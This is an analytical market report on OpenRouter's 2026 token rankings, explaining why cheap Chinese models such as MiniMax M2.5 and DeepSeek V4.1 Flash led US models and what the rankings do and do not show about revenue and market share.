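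The *State of AI* study predicted in December 2025 that customers would become more sensitive to price as the quality of models converged. February's ranking fits that prediction, since M2.5 matched Opus on the test that most developers knew. The study also reported signs that cheap models led people to use more tokens in total, with longer prompts and more attempts. That would help explain why so much of M2.5's traffic seems to have been new rather than taken from other models.

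But MiniMax didn't lower its price in February, so price can't explain why developers used M2.5 so much more than M2.1. MiniMax had charged $0.30 and $1.20 for M2 after a free introductory period in the autumn of 2025, as Willison noted at the time, and its price list has the same figures for M2.1. Even after its peak, M2.5 processed more than four times as many tokens a week as M2.1 had in early February.

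The new model was only moderately better than its predecessor in MiniMax's own tests. The average time to complete a SWE-bench problem fell from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes, about the same as Opus 4.6. The score on a test of reasoning about long documents rose from 62% to 69.5%, and the score on scientific programming from 41% to 44.4%. The launch also came with free offers, just as OpenClaw and other agents were spreading. The low price probably mattered more than before because people were now running agents that used millions of tokens per task, so a price difference that saved a few cents on a chat saved several dollars on a long agent task.

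The ranking of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also counts against the idea that developers chose the Chinese models simply because they were cheaper. GPT-5.2 solved 64.4% of SWE-rebench's February problems at $0.62 each, so it was slightly better and slightly cheaper than GLM-5. Yet GLM-5 was in OpenRouter's top five, and GPT-5.2 wasn't in the top ten. Part of the reason is that OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, and GPT-5.2 used 1.01 million per problem, less than half as many as GLM-5. Developers could also buy GPT-5.2 directly from OpenAI, and those tokens don't appear in the ranking.

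The same effect exaggerates M2.5's lead. On SWE-rebench, M2.5 used 1.8 times as many tokens per problem as Opus 4.6. If those problems are typical of the work developers gave the two models, M2.5 handled only about 2.5 times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, though it used 4.5 times as many tokens.

### Were developers likely to switch?

Low prices attract only customers who are willing to try something new, and OpenRouter's customers evidently were. The *State of AI* study grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many were still using it later. The most loyal groups were those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, with about 40% still active in the fifth month. Most other groups shrank much faster.

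According to OpenRouter, users stay with the first model that solves a problem no earlier model could. They build their software around it and have little reason to change when a cheaper model comes out. Users who haven't found such a model keep switching. This is an interpretation of the retention curves that the study didn't test, but it would explain why Opus 4.6 and M2.5 both gained users in February. Developers with difficult problems may have stayed with Claude, while those with a lot of routine work tried the cheaper M2.5.

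Several groups of DeepSeek users, by contrast, shrank at first and then grew again two or three months later, apparently because people had tried other models and come back. Returning users like these may have helped DeepSeek V3.2 keep its traffic when three new Chinese models arrived. However, the study counted active users, not tokens, so a customer who kept using a model for one small job would look as loyal as one who used it for everything.

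### Why did Gemini 3 Flash keep second place?

Gemini 3 Flash, an American model that lost second place only briefly in late February, had the same attractions as the Chinese models. It tied with M2.5 on the common run of SWE-bench Verified, and it cost $0.26 per problem on SWE-rebench, close to Kimi K2.5's $0.21 and less than a quarter of Opus 4.6's cost. On SWE-rebench's January problems, which had results available in February, it scored 46.7% to M2.5's 39.6%, according to AI Productivity's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters*. It had also done slightly better than Google's larger and more expensive Gemini 3 Pro on the December problems.

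Google also depended less on programmers. The *State of AI* study found that programming had fallen to about 18% of the use of Google's models by late 2025, with the rest spread over translation, science, legal questions and general knowledge. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models. If Gemini 3 Flash had a mix of uses similar to that of Google's models overall, M2.5, built mainly for coding and agents, was a less obvious replacement for most of its traffic.

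## How much did OpenRouter's rankings matter to the US companies?

The lost ranks cost the US companies very little money in early 2026. OpenRouter handled fewer tokens in a week than Google's own API handled in a day. The three Claude models in the late-February top ten brought in at most about 2% of Anthropic's revenue through OpenRouter, but they probably still earned several times as much there as M2.5. The rankings are better evidence of what developers choose when switching is easy than of revenue, although OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the market.

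### How large was OpenRouter next to the companies' own APIs?

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in *Q4 earnings call* on February 4, 2026 that customers were sending Google's models more than 10 billion tokens a minute through its API, which is more than 14.4 trillion a day. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion a minute for its API at its developer conference in October 2025, or 8.64 trillion a day. Both companies published higher rates in the spring.

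| Channel | Date | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 60 trillion |
| Google's API | Late 2025 | 10 billion | 14.4 trillion | 101 trillion |
| OpenRouter, all models | February 16–22, 2026 | about 1.3 billion | 1.7 to 2.0 trillion | 12.1 to 13.95 trillion |
| OpenAI's API | March 2026 | 15 billion | 21.6 trillion | 151 trillion |
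| Google's API | Early 2026 | 16 billion | 23.0 trillion | 161 trillion |

OpenAI's March rate comes from its announcement of new funding (OpenAI, 2026), and Google's later rate comes from its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026).

These calculations treat each company's rate as an average over the whole day. The announcement of OpenRouter's *State of AI* study made the same assumption in estimating that OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day. The companies may also count images, audio and reused text differently from OpenRouter. But Google's API handled about seven times as many tokens as OpenRouter, so differences in counting are unlikely to explain the gap.

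Each US company's traffic on OpenRouter was smaller still. Google's two models in the top ten around February 22 handled 1.275 trillion tokens a week, equal to about 1.3% of the traffic on Google's API. Some of those tokens are probably already counted in Google's figure, since OpenRouter itself buys access from Google. Losing all of those customers would have made little difference to Google. Over the next quarter, its API traffic rose by 6 billion tokens a minute, equivalent to adding the two models' OpenRouter traffic about every two days.

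OpenAI had no model in the top ten in February, but its models accounted for 8.9% of OpenRouter's tokens on one day in early January. If they still had that share in February, their traffic there was equal to 0.7% to 2% of the traffic on OpenAI's own API.

Estimates of OpenRouter's share of all AI use are even lower. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts it at just under 1% of the market for running language models. *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of a technology talk show, puts it at 1–2% of the world's tokens.

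Chinese figures make an estimate in that range believable. Yang cites the head of China's National Data Administration, who said in March that the country used more than 140 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance's Doubao model alone accounted for over 120 trillion a day in April, which Yang attributes mainly to AI-generated video. OpenRouter's 2 trillion a day would equal about 1.4% of China's total, and a smaller share of the world's.

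CGTN and others relied on a very small sample when they used OpenRouter's data to judge worldwide use. Whether Chinese models led worldwide in February depends mostly on how much people used services such as Doubao and the AI summaries in Google's search results, and none of that traffic goes through OpenRouter.

Investors in OpenRouter have made it sound larger. Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026), published in May, put OpenRouter's volume at 15–30% of "all of Google's token run rate" and 20–40% of OpenAI's. OpenRouter was then processing about 4.1 trillion tokens a day. Based on the spring rates in the table, that was 18% of the traffic on Google's API and 19% of the traffic on OpenAI's. These shares are near the bottom of Menlo's ranges, and they would be lower if they counted the tokens Google and OpenAI process in their own apps.

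### What passes through the direct channels?

A developer who uses only Claude has little reason to go through OpenRouter, because buying access directly through Anthropic's API avoids OpenRouter's 5.5% fee.

Large companies often buy through a cloud provider instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, so a company that already rents servers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill. Pichai said that nearly 350 Google Cloud customers each processed more than 100 billion tokens in December 2025, which averages more than 3.2 billion a day. The twentieth-largest app on OpenRouter used 3.56 billion tokens on February 24, so hundreds of Google's customers would have made OpenRouter's list of top apps or come close.

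Subscriptions are the third direct channel. Programmers pay a monthly fee to use a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, up to a usage limit. OpenAI said in March that Codex had more than 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier. Almost none of this subscription use appears on OpenRouter. Some users connect Claude Code to OpenRouter, but the app used only 25.9 billion tokens there on February 24, less than a tenth of OpenClaw's total.

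Heavy users stay on subscriptions because they are cheaper. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) estimated that tokens in a Claude subscription cost about a tenth as much as tokens bought through the API. If that is roughly right, the programmers who used Claude most had the strongest reason to avoid OpenRouter, and its ranking left out many of Claude's most active users.

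### Did Anthropic's subscription limits move traffic?

The same price difference gave people a reason to use their Claude subscriptions in other companies' agents. Tools such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, made this possible by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

Anthropic began blocking this in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, wrote on X that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness" (the software that runs the model as an agent), according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. He added that Anthropic's filters had mistakenly banned some accounts, which the company was restoring.

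Anthropic made the written rule explicit the following month. The blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* dates the new wording to February 17–20. According to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, Anthropic's documentation now prohibited using subscription sign-ins "in any other product, tool, or service". Users protested, and Anthropic replied that it had only clarified existing language. It said "nothing changes around how customers have been using their account" and that it would not cancel accounts, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*.

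By Anthropic's account, it added no new restriction in February, so January is the better date for when the limits took effect. In a November 2026 copy of *Legal and compliance*, Anthropic still reserves subscription sign-ins for Claude Code and its other apps and tells developers of other products to use API keys, which it bills by the token.

Around February, by contrast, OpenAI let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode and two other outside tools, according to the same blog post.

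OpenClaw users who could no longer rely on a Claude subscription had several options, each with a different effect on OpenRouter's totals. Paying for Claude by the token through OpenRouter would have raised Claude's total there, while choosing M2.5 because Claude had become too expensive would have raised M2.5's. Moving to an OpenAI subscription would have added nothing to OpenRouter's totals.

There is no direct evidence of how many people did any of these things. M2.5's traffic peaked on February 15–17, too early for the new wording to have caused the peak, though the January block could have contributed to it. OpenClaw's daily use on OpenRouter doubled between February 6 and 21, but the app was already spreading quickly. Claude's weekly tokens in the top ten rose from 1.18 to 1.59 trillion in the days after the wording changed, but Sonnet 4.6 came out that same week, and its arrival on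 the list accounts for the whole increase.

### From tokens to dollars

Around February 25, M2.5 processed 2.09 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, while the three Claude models in the top ten processed 1.59 trillion combined. But the Claude models were so much more expensive that users almost certainly spent more on them than on M2.5.

This first estimate assumes that 95% of the tokens were prompts, close to the average in the *State of AI* study, and that customers paid list prices with no discount for reused text. A million tokens of M2.5 would then cost 0.95 × $0.30 + 0.05 × $1.20, or about $0.35. By the same calculation, a million tokens would cost $6.00 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $3.60 with either of the two Sonnet models.

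| Model | Tokens in the week | Average price per million | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 2,090 billion | $0.345 | $0.72 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 629 billion | $6.00 | $3.77 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 957 billion | $3.60 | $3.45 million |

Customers therefore spent about $7.2 million on the three Claude models, ten times as much as on M2.5. They also spent more on the Claude models than on all four Chinese models in the top ten combined. GLM-5 cost about $1.11 per million tokens on the same assumptions, and even if all four had cost that much, their 4.53 trillion tokens would have come to $5.0 million.

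Both assumptions could be wrong, so the next table varies them. Where a model gets the discount, 90% of its prompt tokens are reused at a tenth of the normal price, and the rest cost 25% extra for storage.

| Prompt share | Who gets the discount | M2.5 | Three Claude models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Neither | $0.82 million | $8.42 million | 10 |
| 99% | Neither | $0.65 million | $6.26 million | 10 |
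| 95% | Both | $0.25 million | $2.73 million | 11 |
| 99% | Both | $0.16 million | $1.58 million | 10 |
| 95% | Claude only | $0.72 million | $2.73 million | 4 |
| 95% | M2.5 only | $0.25 million | $7.22 million | 28 |

Claude comes out ahead in every row. The share of prompts makes little difference, while the discount greatly changes the amounts but usually has little effect on the ratio. Free use of M2.5 would widen the gap, since those tokens brought in nothing from users. MiniMax also didn't receive all the money customers paid for M2.5, because other companies hosted the model too.

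*OpenRouter Provider Economics* (Vantage, 2026) shows that in November, customers of Claude Opus 5.5 reused almost 90% of their input and paid an average of $1.17 per million input tokens instead of the list price of $8. It also shows reuse of between 49% and 87% for several other models. Developers may have reused less of their input in February, but list prices clearly overstate what they paid.

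OpenRouter's own revenue is a rough check on these amounts. Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026) estimates it at $19 million a year at the end of 2025 and $50 million a year in March 2026. With a fee of about 5%, customers were spending around $7 million a week on all models at the end of 2025 and $19 million a week in March. Without discounts, M2.5 and the three Claude models would account for $7.9 million a week. This is possible for late February, but it leaves rather little for hundreds of other models. The true amount is probably between $3.0 million, which assumes both companies' customers got the discount, and $7.9 million.

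Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) made a similar estimate of spending for the four weeks to mid-April, multiplying each company's tokens by an average price based on current list prices and the mix of models that apps were using. Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens and 46.3% of the spending, while MiniMax had 9.5% of the tokens and 2.1% of the spending. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI together had 36% of the tokens and 78% of the spending. Six Chinese companies had 52% of the tokens and 22% of the spending.

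Codesota's average prices look too high. Its $7.95 per million tokens for Anthropic is more than Opus 4.6 would cost without discounts if 95% of the tokens were prompt tokens. Its figures also add up to about $2.1 billion a year in spending on the platform, roughly twice the amount implied by OpenRouter's revenue. Its relative prices are more reliable. Codesota estimates that an Anthropic token brought in about 17 times as much as a MiniMax token, compared with about 13 times in the February calculation.

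EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) describes spending data that OpenRouter has since published. Between early January and mid-November, paid token use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold. The data leave out free models and customers who bring their own API keys, so they cover less than the token ranking does.

### How were the US companies doing?

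Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was on pace for $19 billion in annual revenue and OpenAI for $25 billion. Anthropic's figure works out to about $365 million a week. The three Claude models' $7.2 million on OpenRouter would be 2.0% of that, and the discounted estimate of $2.7 million would be 0.7%.

An older estimate was higher. TBPN Digest's *Grok Code Fast dominates OpenRouter but the data flatters xAI* (2025) calculated in September 2025 that customers spent about $12 million a month on Claude Sonnet 4 through OpenRouter, around 5% of Anthropic's business revenue. That is probably too high, because OpenRouter's revenue the next month implies that customers spent about $15 million a month on all models combined, and one model is unlikely to have accounted for 80% of that.

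The companies' own figures for early 2026 bear little resemblance to their ranks on OpenRouter:

| Company | Models in the top ten, about February 25 | Growth in its own business |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | API traffic up 60% in a quarter, and cloud revenue up 63% in a year |
| Anthropic | 3 | Annual revenue rate of $19 billion in March, up from about $4 billion in TBPN Digest's 2025 estimate |
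| OpenAI | 0 | API traffic up 150% between October and March, and revenue of $2 billion a month |

The clearest case is OpenAI, which had no model in the top ten throughout February even though its API traffic had grown two and a half times since October. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* (2026) credits part of the quarter's revenue to Codex, whose subscribers' usage mostly doesn't appear on OpenRouter. Google's cloud figure is less informative because it includes storage, databases and other services unrelated to Gemini.

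Anthropic's revenue rose while its share of tokens on OpenRouter fell. Codesota reports that the share dropped from 24.7% to 12.3% in the year to April 2026. The number of tokens rose 5.5-fold over that year, so Anthropic's volume on OpenRouter was a much better guide to its business than its share. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that revenue kept rising, from $47 billion a year in May to $65 billion in July. Google's API also kept growing, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026).

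Any loss on OpenRouter was too small to see in the US companies' totals. Chinese models may still have cost these companies money. Without them, Anthropic might have grown even faster and had to cut prices less later on.

### An early sign, or an unusual group of customers?

The best argument for taking the rankings seriously is that OpenRouter's users have few of the usual reasons to stay with a supplier. Elsewhere, a company may keep using Claude because it has signed a contract or because nobody has time to rewrite the code. Tunguz, a venture investor, grants that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy" but values it as a place where developers compare price and performance daily. If those developers found M2.5 good enough for their agents in February, companies with slower purchasing departments might reach the same conclusion months later.

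There were some signs of interest in Chinese models outside OpenRouter. TBPN Digest reported in February that David Heinemeier Hansson, a founder of the software company 37signals, had made Kimi his everyday model for fixing bugs. Several executives of Fortune 500 companies told Axios that they didn't want to commit to one model yet because the technology was changing so fast. That left them free to adopt cheaper models, though they didn't necessarily have Chinese ones in mind.

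The opposing argument is that OpenRouter attracts people who were always likely to choose a cheap model. Most of its users are independent developers and startups, and customers who are happy with one US company can buy from it directly. Lisk limits his conclusions about substitution to OpenRouter for a similar reason. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the Azure customers they studied kept to one main model. If large companies behave the same way, many may never switch to cheaper models as OpenRouter's developers did, however good those models become.

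xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 led OpenRouter for months in late 2025. TBPN Digest argued at the time that its lead overstated xAI's strength, because the model was very cheap and still free in some coding tools. By early February, its traffic had fallen well below its December level. The model's top rank showed that many developers were willing to try it, but was a poor guide to whether they would keep using it, let alone to what larger companies would do.

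The February ranking is good evidence that developers who could switch easily considered Chinese models good enough for a large amount of agent work. But it is weak evidence about market share, because customers who don't use OpenRouter differ from those who do.

OpenRouter misses some use of Chinese models as well as most use of American ones. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* objected that it leaves out the small models people run on their own computers. Mozilla.ai has an interest here, since the post also promotes its own tool for tracking such use, but the objection is sound. It applies less to M2.5, which is far too large for an ordinary laptop. But a company with enough hardware could host M2.5 itself, and Yang describes many Chinese companies running AI models on private servers.

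## Did the change last?

Chinese models as a group mostly kept the lead, though no single model held it for long. In the Chinese press's count of the nine most-used models, US models led again in the last week of February and for two weeks in April. Chinese models then led every week from April 27 to at least November 22. M2.5 had lost first place by March 22 and was out of the top ten by late April.

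### US models led again, twice

By Lv's count on March 23, Chinese models had led for three consecutive weeks. That run began on March 2, so they can't have been ahead in the week of February 23 to March 1. Coinlive reported that US models overtook Chinese ones in the week of April 13 to 19 for the first time in nearly two months, which supports this, since the last week of February was seven weeks earlier.

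Neither article gives totals for that February week, but the US lead was probably narrow. In CGTN's list from February 28, the four leading Chinese models had between 3.7 and 4.1 trillion tokens. The five leading US models had about 3.3 trillion if the four that CGTN didn't list had stayed at their February 25 levels. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still new and its use was growing quickly, while use of M2.5 was falling, so the US group could easily have moved ahead by March 1.

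The next table gives the press totals in trillions of tokens. The figures marked "about" come from the percentage changes reported a week later.

| Week | Chinese models | US models | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23–March 1 | not reported | ahead | not reported |
| March 2–8 | 4.19 | 3.63 | not reported |
| March 9–15 | 4.69 | 3.29 | about 16.9 |
| March 16–22 | 7.36 | 3.54 | 20.4 |
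| March 23–29 | about 9.9 | about 3.0 | about 22.7 |
| March 30–April 5 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27 |
| April 6–12 | about 5.8 | about 4.1 | not reported |
| April 13–19 | 4.44 | 4.91 | 20.6 |

The US figures have the same weakness as the February totals: they depend on which models reach the list. For March 16 to 22, Lv reports a US rise of 7.3%, while AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* reports a fall of 10.3%. A 10.3% fall would put the US total at about 2.95 trillion, 0.58 trillion below Lv's. That difference is about the size of one model near the bottom of the list. Wallstreetcn says its count merged two versions of a Xiaomi model, which would have freed a place for another model, probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Lv includes.

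Two companies that had no model in the top ten in late February accounted for most of the surge in use of Chinese models in March and early April. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had 4.39 trillion tokens in OpenRouter's ranking from about April 1, far more than M2.5 had in its best week. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus came out the next day. According to the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, it processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens that Saturday, a one-day record and nearly three times M2.5's daily peak. Its free version and a preview version together made up 48% of the Chinese total for the week.

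### Why did the lead change hands in April?

US models led in April mainly because Chinese models lost traffic. In a copy of OpenRouter's ranking from late April, Kimi K2.6, a new model from Moonshot AI, is first with 1.88 trillion tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is second with 1.35 trillion. Chinese models had 45% of the top ten's tokens, down from 73% in a copy from around April 1. Between the two copies, Chinese models' tokens fell by 5.4 trillion, while US models' tokens rose by 1.9 trillion.

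MiMo V2 Pro accounts for at least 3.7 trillion tokens of the Chinese models' loss. It had dropped out of the top ten, so it had fewer tokens than the tenth-place model's 656 billion. None of Alibaba's Qwen models was in the top ten either.

The end of free access probably explains part of the fall. Qwen3.6 Plus had reached first place as a free model. By April 14, Codesota estimated an average price of $0.77 per million tokens for Alibaba's models, so at least some of their use was no longer free. The pattern is clearer for StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which was second around April 1 with a "(free)" label and 1.43 trillion tokens. In the late-April copy, only the paid version remained in the top ten, with 762 billion.

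OpenClaw, the personal agent behind much of February's growth, also lost traffic. Its total on OpenRouter's app list, which is probably for a single day, fell from 894 to 307 billion tokens between the two copies. At those rates, it used about 4 trillion fewer tokens a week. Cline's total fell from 126 to 26 billion. The app lists don't show whether people stopped using these agents, moved to another service or left because a free offer had ended.

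Most of the US gain came from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 rose 180% to 1.17 trillion tokens, which fits a launch the week before. Total usage of Claude models in the top ten grew from 2.03 to 3.18 trillion tokens, even though Opus 4.6 was losing users to its successor. Another third of the US gain came from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which was free. Free access therefore helped the US total in April too, and without Nemotron the two countries' totals would have been much closer.

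### Thirty weeks in the lead

The current Chinese run began in the week of April 27. DeepSeek's V4 Flash may have started it, since the preview version probably came out on April 23, judging by the "0423" in its name. By about June, according to Hwang, V4 Flash was the most-used model with 4.63 trillion tokens, followed by MiniMax's M3 with 4.13 trillion. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the top five were all Chinese open-weight models, each from a different company.

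The press totals from August onward are much larger than those from the spring (again in trillions of tokens):

| Week | Chinese models | US models | Whole platform | Most-used model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 3–9 | 34.25 | 9.17 | 69 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 8.83 |
| September 7–13 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 18.2 |
| October 5–11 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 172 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 41 |
| November 16–22 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 65 |

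The August figures come from 华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026), the September figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the October figures from Chu. Yicai Global also gives the November totals. Its count of 30 consecutive weeks is consistent with the counts of 15, 20 and 24 in the earlier reports.

In February, it was uncertain whether Chinese models had a majority of all OpenRouter traffic, but by November they did. Six Chinese models alone accounted for 111.16 trillion tokens, or 53% of the platform's total. The three US models in the top nine had 9%, and the remaining 38% went to models outside the top nine, many of them probably Chinese or American.

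The US total reported in the press also grew about sevenfold, from 2.7 trillion tokens in the week of February 16 to 22 to 19.21 trillion in the week to November 22. The whole platform grew about fifteenfold or more, so US models kept losing share while gaining volume, as they had in February.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 took first place in the week to October 25 (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). Much of these models' traffic is text that agents send repeatedly. About 90% of the tokens for V4.1 Flash were reused input, which cost around $0.006 per million. If the 1017 version had the same share and price, the reused part of its 65 trillion tokens cost customers only about $350,000 for the week.

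### A US model in first place

In the September week, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the most-used model on OpenRouter, up from fifth a month earlier, in the week of August 3 to 9. Chinese models, however, had nearly three times as many tokens in total. In August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting Luna's price by 80% to keep customers who were moving to cheaper Chinese models.

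Luna's rise is good evidence that developers on OpenRouter had no particular attachment to Chinese models and would use an American one heavily if it was cheap enough. Other changes may have helped Luna, though, and it didn't stay first. The US total also depended heavily on Luna, which had 83% of the US tokens that the press counted that week.

By mid-November, OpenAI had two models in OpenRouter's top ten, up from none in February. Its newer GPT-6 Luna was fifth with 7.68 trillion tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol was tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth with 6.98 trillion. Google and xAI had dropped out of the top ten. The other seven models were Chinese and had 87% of the top ten's tokens.

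### Why do OpenAI and Google rank higher by requests?

OpenRouter's chart of companies by requests looks quite different from its token rankings. For the week beginning November 2, DeepSeek had 31.8% of requests, OpenAI 19.3% and Google 13.6%. Tencent, whose Hy4 model ranked second by tokens, had only 2.3%.

The most likely explanation is that customers send OpenAI's and Google's models shorter requests. In the mid-November top ten, DeepSeek's models processed 6.4 times as many tokens as OpenAI's, but DeepSeek received only 1.6 times as many requests as OpenAI. If the companies' smaller models don't change the comparison much, the average DeepSeek request was about four times as long as the average OpenAI request.

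OpenRouter's figures for short requests support this. In its 10,000-token category, GPT-6 Luna received 311 million requests in a week and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 received 252 million, though the DeepSeek model processed more than seven times as many tokens overall.

There is less direct evidence for Google. Only a small part of its models' use in late 2025 was for programming, and tasks such as translation usually need less text than a coding agent does. Google's customers may also be spread over more models, which would keep each model out of the top ten without reducing Google's share of requests.

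### What happened to the February leaders?

Newer models, often from the same companies, replaced most of the Chinese models that led in February. The table shows each company's models in OpenRouter's weekly top ten.

| Company | About February 22 | About April 1 | Late April | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M2.5, 1st | M2.7, 3rd; M2.5, 9th | M2.7, 6th | none |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, 2nd | none | Kimi K2.6, 1st | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 9th |
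| Z.ai | GLM-5, 3rd | GLM 5 Turbo, 8th | none | GLM 5.3 Flash, 4th |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, 5th | V3.2, 4th | V3.2, 3rd | V4.1 Flash 1017, 1st; V4.1 Flash, 3rd |

M2.5 was still third in the week of March 16 to 22. Many customers seem to have switched to M2.7 when MiniMax released it. Around April 1 the two models together had 2.09 trillion tokens, as many as M2.5 alone had around February 25, so MiniMax had kept its traffic even though M2.5 had lost most of its own. MiniMax lost much of that traffic later in April, recovered with M3, and was outside the weekly top ten again by mid-November.

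Kimi K2.5 dropped out of the top ten even sooner, but it remained in use elsewhere. Lv reported that the coding company Cursor admitted in March that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Use of Composer in Cursor's own product doesn't count toward Kimi's total on OpenRouter.

DeepSeek V3.2, the exception, never led in these copies, but its usage grew from 742 billion tokens in February to 1.24 trillion in late April. Its successors then benefited because developers switch models quickly. V4.1 Flash processed about 1 trillion tokens in the 24 hours after its release on September 10, as many as all of OpenRouter did in a day in November 2025.

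Tunguz says that use of open models generally jumps when several new ones come out together. These jumps make a single week's ranking a poor forecast of which model will lead a month later. Chinese companies' success as a group lasted longer because several of them kept releasing cheap models, so when one model became less popular, another usually took its place.

### US companies moved further toward Chinese models

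US companies' use of Chinese models rose well above its February level. Quartz and CNBC reported in early July that Chinese models had accounted for as much as 46% of these companies' tokens on OpenRouter, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, told CNBC that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

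Higher figures followed within weeks. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of roughly 60%. Webull's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals* and Wallstreetcn both report a record of 58%, but they also say the share was briefly 63% in the first week of July, so 58% can be a record only if it is an average over several weeks.

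The two accounts are also hard to reconcile, because the share peaked at 46% in one and reached 63% at about the same time in the other. CNBC's data may have ended before July, or the two sets of figures may use different definitions of a US company. Both show a large rise, but the exact level is uncertain.

Even by the higher figures, US companies probably used more American models as well as more Chinese ones. The Chinese share of their use rose from about 19% in mid-January to 58%, so their total use had to roughly double for their use of non-Chinese models to stay the same. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew more than fivefold between early February and the end of July.

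Spending outside OpenRouter changed much less. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from Ramp, an expense-management company, on its business customers. Among those that paid for AI, the share buying from platforms that host open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found no effect yet on spending with OpenAI or Anthropic, and both gained customers in July.

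Some companies did replace American models. Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3 after relying on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These two cases don't show how common such changes are, but OpenRouter's token totals would miss both if the companies run the models themselves.

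### OpenRouter earned less per token

OpenRouter charges a percentage of what customers spend, so it earns less on cheaper tokens. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026) estimated the company's annualized revenue at $140 million in July, up from Sacra's estimate of $50 million in March. Asplund also wrote that revenue per token had fallen about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models.

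The 60% fall doesn't fit Asplund's other figures if it describes the change since March. Token volume nearly tripled and revenue grew 2.8-fold, so revenue per token would have fallen by less than a tenth. The 60% may cover a longer period.

OpenRouter's later spending data show that customers spent about 83% less per paid token on average in mid-November than in early January, because paid token use grew much faster than spending. If OpenRouter's fee stayed the same, its revenue per paid token fell by the same proportion. Its total revenue still grew because customers used many more tokens.

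### The House report on Chinese models

The growing use of Chinese models also drew attention in Congress. On November 20, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of them. The investigation behind the report began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). It focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor.

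The report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website (2026) attributes adoption to low cost, easy customization and performance close to that of the best models. It also finds that American companies lack a domestic open-weight model that competes at the same price. Both findings are consistent with OpenRouter's February rankings.

Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Their use of these models wouldn't appear in the developers' sales, or on OpenRouter if the companies run the models themselves.

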